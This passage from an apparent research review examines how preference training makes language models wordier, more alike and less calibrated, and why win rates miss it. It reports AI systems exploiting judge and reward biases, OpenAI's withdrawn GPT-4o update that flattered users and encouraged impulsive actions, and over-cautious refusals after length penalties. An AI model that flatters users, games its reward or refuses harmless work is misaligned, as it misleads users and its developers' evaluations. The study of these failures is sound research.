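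The researchers then tested whether people prefer such words. The tuned model wrote many versions of each abstract from the same keywords, and the researchers picked 30 pairs of similar length, one version with many of the suspect words and one with few. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where developers often hire raters. After the researchers excluded careless participants, the rest preferred the version with more of the suspect words in 52.4% of 4,039 judgements.

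A preference this small would matter. If the starting split is even, the formula for the optimal policy gives the preferred option a 72% share at a beta of 0.1.

It is less certain whether the preference is real. Juzek and Ward report it as highly significant, but their test treats all the judgements as independent, although each person made up to 20. Their second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs, but compares the 52.4% with zero rather than 50%. The standard error it implies is about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors from an even split.

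"Nuanced", the word with the largest increase, also fits the explanation badly. It became more than 80 times as common after tuning, though that figure is unreliable because the base model used the word only about once in 2.3 million words. When the wordier version in a pair contained "nuanced", only 46.6% of judgements favoured that version, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out and put people off, as "delve" had in their earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), which recruited 201 participants in India. People who dislike a word once they notice it may still have rewarded it when it was rare, but nobody has tested this. The increase could also have come from supervised fine-tuning, which is another difference between the two Llama versions.

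### Elias the lighthouse keeper

A request for a story leaves almost everything open, which makes repetition easy to count in fiction. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by giving five variants of "Write a story" to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

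The 88.3% figure is high partly because the researchers chose words that were common in these stories. The comparison with other texts does not have this problem. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Fiction in Olmo 3's pretraining data | Fiction in Olmo 3's post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
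| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |

Olmo 3 is the only one of these model families whose training data the researchers could search. They found 78,958 stories in its post-training data, and 3,053 of them (about 4%) contained at least one of the 11 words. Many of the others were fan fiction, and some had adult content. The names are far more common in post-training fiction than in novels, which suggests that they come from post-training. The evidence is weaker for the lighthouse, which is only about twice as common in post-training fiction as in novels.

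At least one of the words appeared in 3.0% of stories in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. These figures do not establish that preference training promoted the pattern, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the chosen answers in the DPO data. If the rejected stories mentioned Elias just as often, the pairs would not train the model to favour the name. They also did not retrain the model without these stories.

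Hamilton and Mimno say a small set of examples has a disproportionate effect, since 4% of the training stories resemble 88% of the output. But the two percentages come from different kinds of request. The training stories include answers to specific requests, such as fan fiction about a particular cartoon, which would not produce a lighthouse keeper, while the test prompts specified nothing. A better comparison would use only training stories that answered equally open requests, and the words may be much more common in those. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult material, leaving the lighthouse as a safe choice, but they do not test this.

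Language models reuse a small set of character names in fiction, and banning those names does not solve the problem. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in four languages. The probability that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name averaged 7.3%, the same as if a model used about 14 names equally often. When the prompt listed forbidden names, models overused other names instead, and the share of names that appear in civil registries fell by more than half.

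Their successful method tracks how often names appear across stories. The model writes a story with placeholders for names and then proposes several sets of names, and a program favours sets whose names have seldom appeared before. This cut the probability to 0.4%, equivalent to choosing among about 250 equally common names. The method changes only the names, so a story about a lighthouse keeper is still about a lighthouse keeper.

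### Different models, similar answers

The lighthouse stories came from four developers' models, which raises the question of how alike different models are. The best-known study of this is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that users had sent to a chatbot, for things like a motto or a product description. They put 100 of these to more than 70 models and drew 50 answers per model to each request. The paper reports 25 of the models in detail. The researchers compared answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and near 0 for unrelated texts.

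Jiang and colleagues measured how similar language models' answers to the same request were. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from unrelated developers, reached 0.81 and used several of the same phrases to describe an iPhone case. When the researchers pooled all 1,250 answers to a request, the 50 most similar came from about eight models on average.

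Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers lack a fair baseline. Jiang and colleagues compare them with the similarity of random pairs, 0.1 to 0.2, but those pairs mostly answer different requests. Two answers to the same request share a topic and vocabulary even when their ideas differ. Using responses from 43 of the original models, Schaeffer and colleagues measured the similarity of answers that expressed different ideas, such as one metaphor of time as a river and another of time as a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That share is about two to three times the new baseline, a much smaller gap than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

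The count of eight models is also hard to interpret. If every model wrote alike, the 50 most similar answers would come from about 22 of the 25 models. If each model had its own distinct style, those answers might all come from one model. Eight lies between the two, and nobody knows what the count would be for 25 human writers.

In the study's most famous example, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers appeared to form two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. In the original responses, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving, so there was one dominant idea with many rare alternatives. But time was among the least varied of 12 topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Only a matched sample of human answers could show whether models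 use the comparison more than people do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one in a small pilot but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### Shared meaning, different form

Embedding similarity also misses much of what readers mean by style. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked people to rate 90 pairs of answers separately for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of meaning. Its correlation with the ratings of form was 0.14, which was not statistically significant. Matching the answers sentence by sentence gave a higher correlation with the ratings of meaning, at 0.61.

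Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 279 open-ended requests using 25 measures. The table shows five of the measures as average distances, so larger numbers mean less similar answers.

| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Difference in exact wording (BLEU) | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Difference in length, in characters | 486 | 1,511 | 2,296 |
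| Mismatch in use of headers | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Mismatch in use of stock openings | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Switching to another model makes little difference on the first measure but a large difference on the last two, because each model handles headers and opening phrases consistently but differently from other models. A user who always talks to the same assistant would therefore see strong style collapse even if assistants remained distinguishable from one another.

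The trend over time also depends on the measure. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) used embeddings to compare three years of models and found a significant decline in the variety of their output. Qiu and colleagues also found that the embedding distance between models in five open families fell by 10% from 2024 to 2026. But the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6%, and models diverged on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. Each model's own answers became more alike on 17 of 22. The newer models also differ in size and architecture, so the trend cannot be attributed to any one change in training.

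Models may resemble one another because developers train on much of the same web text, buy data from the same suppliers or use one another's models to write examples. Jiang and colleagues do not identify the cause. Qiu and colleagues offer some evidence by comparing two open recipes, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, at each stage of training. The embedding distance between the two models fell from 0.25 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.17 after DPO and 0.16 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, while their use of headers and stock phrases became less similar. Preference training thus made the content of their answers more similar. But both recipes come from the Allen Institute for AI, so the cause could be either similar preference data or the method itself.

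### Effects on writers and readers

People who use chatbots to edit their prose may take on some of the models' uniformity. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues examined more than 880,000 texts. They scored the complexity of the writing in Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science papers, and measured how much the scores varied within each source each month. After ChatGPT's release, the variation declined in all three, although among the papers it had already been falling and the decline became steeper. A rise in the share of texts that a detector attributed to AI predicted later declines in variation for the stories and the papers, but not for the news articles.

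Other changes since 2022 could have contributed to these trends, so the researchers also ran an experiment in which GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote 1,000 older Reddit stories and 1,000 older papers. Variation in complexity usually fell. It halved when Llama rephrased the stories, but rose when Llama corrected the grammar of the papers. In further tests on texts by authors with known traits, rewriting made it harder for classifiers to infer an author's age, politics or personality. The three models are now old, and the experiment does not show which stage of their training caused these changes.

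Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewriting preserves meaning, because most rewrites had an embedding similarity above 0.95 to the original. But *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Jaques, 2026) reports that models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct the grammar. Both results may hold, because texts that make different claims about the same topic can have similar embeddings. In the paper's user study, heavy reliance on a model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were supposed to answer, which resembles the evasive kind of hedging.

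The range of information may matter more to readers than style. A Copenhagen-led team asked 27 models about 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons and K-pop, using 200 differently worded prompts per topic, and split the answers into about 70 million separate claims. According to the University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), every model gave a narrower range of claims than a Google search. The most varied model, GPT-5, was at least 18.7% less varied than the search.

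The underlying paper, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), reports a more encouraging trend, with newer models generally making a wider range of claims than older ones. Letting a model retrieve documents before it answers widens the range further. This is hard to reconcile with a steady collapse of content as developers train harder. A search engine also has an advantage unrelated to training, because its results come from many authors, and a single human expert would probably cover a narrower range than it does too. On topics specific to one country, the claims models made without retrieval reflected English-language sources more than local ones.

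## Why win rates and user ratings miss these failures

A model can keep winning comparisons while its answers become wordier, more alike or less well calibrated. The judge may favour the same features that training has exaggerated. Judges also normally see only one answer from each model, which isn't enough to assess variety or calibration. Finally, developers often test bias corrections on a fixed set of answers, which may differ from those the trained model later writes.

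### Judges with the same bias

If raters favour long answers, a policy trained on their choices will write longer ones, and similar raters will then prefer that policy. Using language models as judges does not solve this. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that their preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that human judges make mistakes too. Hosking and colleagues found that people were less likely to spot factual errors in assertive answers, and Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that RLHF raised human approval while barely changing correctness.

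Researchers have measured the judge's length bias and tried to subtract it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) examines this bias in AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark of 805 instructions. A version of GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with those of a baseline, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. The baseline model won only 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, but 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

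Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model wins) = σ(model term + φ · tanh(d/s) + instruction term)

The model term measures the model's quality relative to the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The difference in length between the two answers is d, and s is its standard deviation. The tanh function flattens out, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from extra length. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on that model. After fitting the regression, the researchers set d to zero to predict the win rate for answers of equal length.

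Suppose a model's term is −0.4, φ is 1, the instruction term is zero, and every answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The regression predicts a win rate of 59%, but without the length term it predicts 40%. The model therefore wins most comparisons only because it writes more.

The correction narrowed the range of the baseline's win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6% and reordered the leaderboard. A 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. A Mistral model tuned with DPO wrote answers 28% longer than the baseline's and fell eight places. The largest drops were among open models trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that their developers had exploited the judge's bias towards longer answers.

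Across 38 models, the correction also raised the scores' rank correlation with rankings based on human votes from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07). However, the voters favour long answers too, so closer agreement does not prove that the bias is gone.

The correction also removes everything that goes with length, including useful detail, and developers can still use length to influence the corrected score. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) changed only the length they requested from one model, and its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and kept only strong ones of about the baseline's length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction treated the losses as an effect of brevity and gave 25.9%. Their final version limits the size of φ, which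 reduced the figure to 12.2%.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

The human votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the organisation behind the site, added four features to the regression that produces its rankings: length, and the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. Each feature is the difference between the two answers divided by their sum. A 40-token answer against a 20-token one therefore scores 0.33 for length, while 520 tokens against 500 scores only 0.02. LMSYS then normalised the features to make their coefficients comparable.

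In LMSYS's regression, length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If normalising gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, a length advantage of one standard deviation raises the chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 56%. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent appeal of lists came from the extra length of the answers that contained them.

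| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

After the ranking was adjusted for style, the leader kept its place, so style did not explain its position. Grok-2 mini fell 12 places. The adjustment cannot show which ranking is right, because length and quality may have a common cause. For example, LMSYS notes that explaining the reasoning step by step may make an answer both longer and better.

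Arena, as the site is now called, later added emoji count and emotional tone to the regression. A very positive answer beat a neutral one 64% of the time. With these features included, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.7, which had a more subdued style, rose.

### The dispute over Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's launch announcement in April 2025, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, gave a score of 1417 on the site then called LMArena for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, but Meta released a different version for download. LMArena said in a statement, also quoted by Willison, that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also changed its leaderboard policies and published more than 2,000 of the model's contests.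 The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's answers in these contests were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that LMArena ranked the downloadable version 32nd, below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that the customised one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models, and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". But readers were not told that its score did not apply to the model they could download.

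The votes were genuine, and visitors preferred the experimental version's answers. The two versions may differ in more than style, so the gap in rank cannot be attributed to style alone. Still, the case shows that a developer can produce a model specifically to win such votes, and that its rank may be a poor guide to a closely related model.

Correcting for length has since become common in research. Several of the 2025 and 2026 papers that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed rely on length-controlled AlpacaEval as evidence that a new training method works. That correction covers only length, and although Arena corrects for more features, unwarranted confidence is not one of them. A judge who finds certainty persuasive can therefore still favour an overconfident answer.

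### A perfect story, a thousand times

Even an unbiased judge would miss repetition when comparing one response from each model. For example, one model might answer every request for a story with the same excellent tale about a retired clockmaker, while its rival writes a different story each time, always good but never quite as good. A thousand people asking for a story would all get the same one from the first model, but a judge who sees one story from each model will always choose the clockmaker tale. The first model therefore has a win rate of 100%, and collecting more votes only makes that figure more precise.

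Win rate doesn't merely overlook this collapse. It is highest when the collapse is complete. If w(y) is the probability that answer y beats the opponent's answer, a policy's win rate on a prompt is

Σ π(y) · w(y)

A policy's win rate is the average of its outputs' win rates, weighted by how often it produces each one, so it can't exceed the win rate of its best output. Suppose three stories would win 70%, 68% and 60% of their comparisons. A policy that writes each of them equally often wins 66%, while one that always writes the first wins 70%. If all three would win 70%, every mixture of them also wins 70%, so win rate doesn't reward variety even when variety wouldn't lower it.

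User ratings have the same limitation when each person rates one reply. A thousand people may each give the same clockmaker story a thumbs-up because none of them sees what the others received. This limitation explains how the finished Olmo 3 models could win over 97% of fiction comparisons with their base model after losing most of its variety.

Accuracy is also an average over single answers. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, cites a case from a study by Pandey in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of its output fell 6.5-fold. The system was an AI agent in use, so the case is not evidence that preference training causes such a loss. Bajaj distinguishes failures that no available measurement could detect from those that go unnoticed because nobody has set up the right measurement. Loss of variety is the second kind,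 since anyone who can send a model the same prompt several times can measure it.

Calibration is also difficult to judge, because measuring it requires many answers and a way to check them. A judge who sees a single answer can only decide whether its confidence sounds appropriate.

### A length penalty that damaged accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues study what happens when developers remove one bias from a reward. They argue that training may then exploit another bias that is correlated with the first, which they call reward bias substitution. To test this, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The reward came from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, minus a penalty for length:

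reward = r − λ · (number of tokens)/100

With λ set to 8, an answer that is 30 tokens shorter gains 2.4 points. The researchers trained four models with different random seeds at each of three penalty strengths, including zero.

| | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
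| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| ECE on TriviaQA | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC on TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened answers and left the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, steady, so a developer who checked only those two measures would have concluded that it worked. But on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, the strongest penalty made the model wrong more often and slightly more confident. Its confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left confidence and accuracy where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the damage.

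The size of the damage is uncertain. At the strongest penalty, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 29% to 52%, and most of the changes at the weaker penalty could be noise. The experiment also covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Sycophancy, measured by whether the model abandoned its answers when a user objected, showed no consistent change.

Mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points without the penalty and by 43 with the strongest one. Falling accuracy accounted for 15 of the 19 extra points and rising confidence for only 4, so "overconfidence" describes the result less well than the paper's summary implies.

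The substitution explanation is plausible but incomplete. Reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, and a length penalty further rewards dropping the hedges. But this does not explain why factual accuracy fell so far, and Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model favoured stated confidence in these policies' answers. They find some support for the explanation in work by Miao and colleagues, who applied the same kind of penalty to three other models. Those policies still deteriorated late in training, but through over-cautious refusals. Penalising length may therefore lead to different faults depending on the models involved.

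### Why a fixed set of answers cannot settle it

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on an audit set, a fixed collection of prompts and answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known.

The proof keeps the audit set, the reward and the correction the same, and changes only the policy that training starts from. In a simplified version, suppose each answer has a length, a confidence and a quality, each measured in standard deviations and normally distributed in the starting policy's answers. The original reward includes one point per unit of length, which the correction removes. With a beta of 1, the formula for the optimal policy implies that the correction lowers average length by one unit and changes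 the average of each other feature by minus its correlation with length in the starting policy's answers. If longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5, the correction raises average confidence by 0.5 units.

| Longer answers from the starting policy tend to be | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse, with no difference in confidence | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
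| Worse and less confident | +0.5 | +0.3 | Improvement with a new bias |
| Better and less confident | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| Better, with no difference in confidence | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

The audit set contains the same answers with the same scores in all four cases, so every statistic computed from it is the same. Adding more answers, or new categories of answers, does not help unless they come from the policies in question.

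The theorem shows that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common. It also assumes that the audit answers come from somewhere other than the starting policy. In this simplified example, a sample of the starting policy's own answers would reveal the correlations and make the outcome predictable. Audit scores also have some practical value. In a study described by Lamparth and colleagues, Xueru Wen and colleagues trained policies against ten reward models. The reward models' accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the policies' results under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO.

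The proof does not apply to length-controlled AlpacaEval or Chatbot Arena, because they judge answers that the trained model writes. They can detect a fall in quality to the extent that their judges recognise it. But they do not report changes in confidence or other features, so they cannot show whether an improvement also brought a new bias.

A second theorem establishes what evidence is enough. Researchers need answers from two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward, and must measure the change in true quality and in every irrelevant feature that the reward might favour. These measurements identify the outcome almost by definition. In practice, however, someone has to measure true quality and decide which features to track, and an untracked bias can still grow unnoticed. As a minimum, Lamparth and colleagues recommend best-of-n or a short reinforcement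 learning run from at least two different starting models, with reports on length, confidence and sycophancy.

### Tests of published corrections

A correction for length bias can pass an audit across all prompts and still fail in best-of-n selection, which compares only answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues tested a method by Huang and colleagues that fits a curve to the relation between reward and length, then subtracts it from the reward. Over five reward models, the average absolute correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all prompts were pooled. Within prompts, it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and for some reward models the correlation changed direction.

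When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers, the choices of two corrected models had length-controlled win rates of only 48.7% and 48.2% against those of the uncorrected versions. One of the two also became less accurate at picking solutions to school mathematics problems, falling from 71.5% to 67.9%. Two other reward models improved a little. The method of Fein and colleagues, who include three of this study's authors, did better, improving the choices of four reward models, but the fifth model's choices won only 46.2% of their comparisons.

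The researchers also reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward biases. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these came from the tests just described. Another 12 reported better results from trained policies but did not measure enough other features to rule out a new bias. The remaining 13 either did not isolate the correction's effect on a trained policy's quality or did not measure it. None of the 30 met the full standard, and none measured confidence in the trained policy's answers.

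This finding is about missing evidence, and many of the 30 methods may work well. The standard is also stricter than the one they were designed to meet. A few papers did measure something besides quality. One found that refusals of harmless requests were 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more common after the correction.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is the best-known example of a model that users rated well but its developer soon judged faulty. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

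The update generally looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the update because users had responded well.

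By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

Bias in user ratings explains much of what went wrong. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says can favour agreeable answers. The A/B tests also relied partly on such ratings, so they had the same bias. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, although each change had looked beneficial alone. This is the company's early assessment, and it did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time.

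Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, attributes the decision to launch to researchers' habit of trusting what they can measure over a gut feeling. OpenAI has since said it will block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good, and will give more weight to hands-on testing. The episode is weak evidence that testers' instincts are generally reliable. Lambert notes that models that feel odd are common, and OpenAI does not say how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

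### What people choose

Win rates are defensible because they record what people choose more directly than any other common measure. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues presented the site as a way to evaluate models by human preference, using more than 240,000 votes from a varied group of users on prompts they wrote themselves. Style is part of what these users choose. Someone who finds a list easier to read has a reason to vote for it, and a correction that discounts the list replaces the reader's judgement with the researcher's.

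This is a good reason to keep collecting votes and to publish both the raw and the corrected rankings, but a much weaker reason to rely on votes alone. A vote records which of two answers someone preferred when they saw them. The voter may not know whether the answer is true, what the model would have told someone else, or whether they will still value its advice next week. The reaction to the GPT-4o update also came from users, but only after far more people had used it for several days.

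Lambert suggests that the withdrawn model may have been a better assistant in most conversations and failed mainly in personal reflection and debate. If so, the A/B test could have measured the average preference correctly and still missed the problem. If users prefer a new model 55% of the time in 95% of conversations, and only 10% of the time in the rest, its overall win rate is about 53%.

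## Which measurements give early warning

Developers want a measurement that changes before quality falls, so that they can stop a run in time. To show that a measurement does this, researchers need to see it change in bad runs, measure quality frequently in those same runs, and count false alarms in healthy runs. The proxy reward keeps rising during over-optimisation, so a statistic that changes before the reward falls may still change long after quality has peaked. Few published studies meet these conditions, and most of those with timing evidence concern training on checkable answers, not preference training.

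### The claim of 30 to 100 steps' warning

Verma (2026), a practitioner, makes the boldest claim about timing. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma writes that most failed runs show signs of trouble 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. The signs are falling token entropy, a shrinking spread of rewards among answers to the same prompt, spikes in KL divergence or gradient size, and, in agents that use tools, a rise in badly formatted output. Verma considers entropy the most predictive, treats a steady fall from about 0.4 towards 0.05 as a bad sign, and advises intervening when entropy has stayed below 0.10 for about 10 steps.

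The book is about training on checkable answers, and the chapter that makes the claim gives no lead times for individual runs. Verma's catalogue of failures does give step ranges, such as 20 to 50 for entropy collapse and 50 to 150 for repetitive text that earns a high reward. But these ranges describe when the signs typically appear, not how long they precede a fall in reward.

Verma reports that in four versions of a search agent, the number of search turns per question spiked about 15 steps before the reward collapsed. All four versions used an experimental reward design that failed, and at least two learned nothing, so they show how a failing run gets worse rather than how a successful run passes its peak. The suggested alarm threshold, 1.5 times the usual number of turns, is a rule of thumb fitted to the same runs. This measurement also can't be used on an ordinary chat model, which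 has no search turns.

A warning that the reward is about to fall is also of little use against over-optimisation, because the reward may never fall. In one of Verma's own runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy declined.

Low entropy is not always a bad sign. Verma describes one search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 as learning stalled, and other runs in which low entropy accompanied useful improvement. In two further versions, an entropy bonus could raise entropy so much that the text became incoherent, which an alarm set only for low entropy would miss. Verma advises reading entropy together with validation results in such cases.

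### Entropy before and during reinforcement learning

An entropy measurement taken before reinforcement learning is at least certain to precede any problems that arise during it. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, tested such measurements on programming problems with checkable answers. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for between 1 and 5.8 passes through the same data, then trained each version for 400 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO.

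More fine-tuning lowered the starting entropy from 0.227 to 0.120 nats and raised first-attempt accuracy from 15.1% to 18.7%. But it also lowered the model's best later score under GRPO (the share of problems solved within 10 attempts) from 80.6% to 48.1%, so the version with the highest first-attempt accuracy was the worst one to train further.

The same warning would have been false for a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. More fine-tuning cut its starting entropy from 0.399 to 0.185 nats, but every version later peaked between 86% and 89%.

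Measurements taken during training gave little warning. In one run of the most heavily fine-tuned Qwen version, entropy and the score both fell between steps 50 and 200. Aphale and Liu also propose measuring how far entropy drops between steps 10 and 150, but this version's score was highest at step 50, the first evaluation, 100 steps before that measurement would be complete. The version with 3.8 passes had the second-worst result, even though its starting entropy was the second highest and its entropy drop the second smallest in the runs used to calibrate the test.

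### Entropy and win probability under DPO

The most relevant evidence for preference training comes from Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), who tracked entropy and win probability through the same runs in *Understanding Likelihood Over-Optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, and tried six settings of each method. A separate reward model scored their models' answers to 433 prompts and those of other models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and they calculated win probability from the score differences. Instead of sampling many answers per prompt, which takes more compute, they estimated entropy from the 10 most likely next tokens.

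Under DPO and IPO, entropy first rose and then fell. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the falling probability of the chosen answers. The tokens in those answers are initially among the model's likeliest, so lowering their probability evens out the distribution and raises entropy. Once they become less likely than the alternatives, lowering their probability further makes the distribution uneven again, and entropy falls. With two possible tokens, for example, an 80:20 split has an entropy of 0.50 nats, an even split has 0.69, and a 20:80 split has 0.50 again. A fixed lower limit on entropy therefore cannot distinguish the first split from the last, even though the model's preferred token has changed.

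Shi and colleagues describe falling entropy as a strong predictor of declining performance, but the turning points in entropy and win probability often coincided, so entropy may give no advance warning. A developer also recognises a turning point only when later readings are lower, and by then quality has usually begun to fall too. Entropy is still useful because it takes much less computation than a win rate.

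Under the hinge loss, entropy among the 10 likeliest tokens kept rising even as performance declined. The total probability of those tokens fell, so the model chose improbable tokens more often, which can cause faults such as switching languages mid-answer. An alarm for falling entropy would have missed this decline. It would also have failed in Çağatan and Akgün's RLHF experiments, where entropy rose in over-optimised runs and fell in stable ones. Whether rising or falling entropy is a warning sign therefore depends on the training method.

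Shi and colleagues also counted distinct n-grams across prompts. Under DPO and IPO, this count kept rising after entropy had reversed direction. Word-level variety similarly rose in the Olmo 3 stories while the stories became more alike in meaning. Neither of Shi and colleagues' measures shows how many different ideas a model offers for one prompt, so we can't tell from their study whether that kind of variety declines before win probability does.

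One of their results suggests that a fall in factual accuracy might be an earlier sign. Models that gave the chosen answers a higher probability did better on factual questions, but win probability was highest in models that gave those answers a moderate probability. If training steadily lowers the probability of the chosen answers, factual accuracy could start to fall while win probability is still rising. This is only a possibility, because they plotted factual accuracy against the probability of the chosen answers, not against training time.

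### Reward spread, KL divergence and length

Algorithms such as GRPO learn by comparing answers to the same prompt, so they learn nothing from a group in which every answer earns the same reward. Aphale and Liu calculate how often this happens when answers are graded only as right or wrong. If the model solves a problem with probability p, all g answers in a group are wrong with probability (1 − p)^g. For groups of 8, this probability is 50% when p is 8.3% and 85% when p is 2%.

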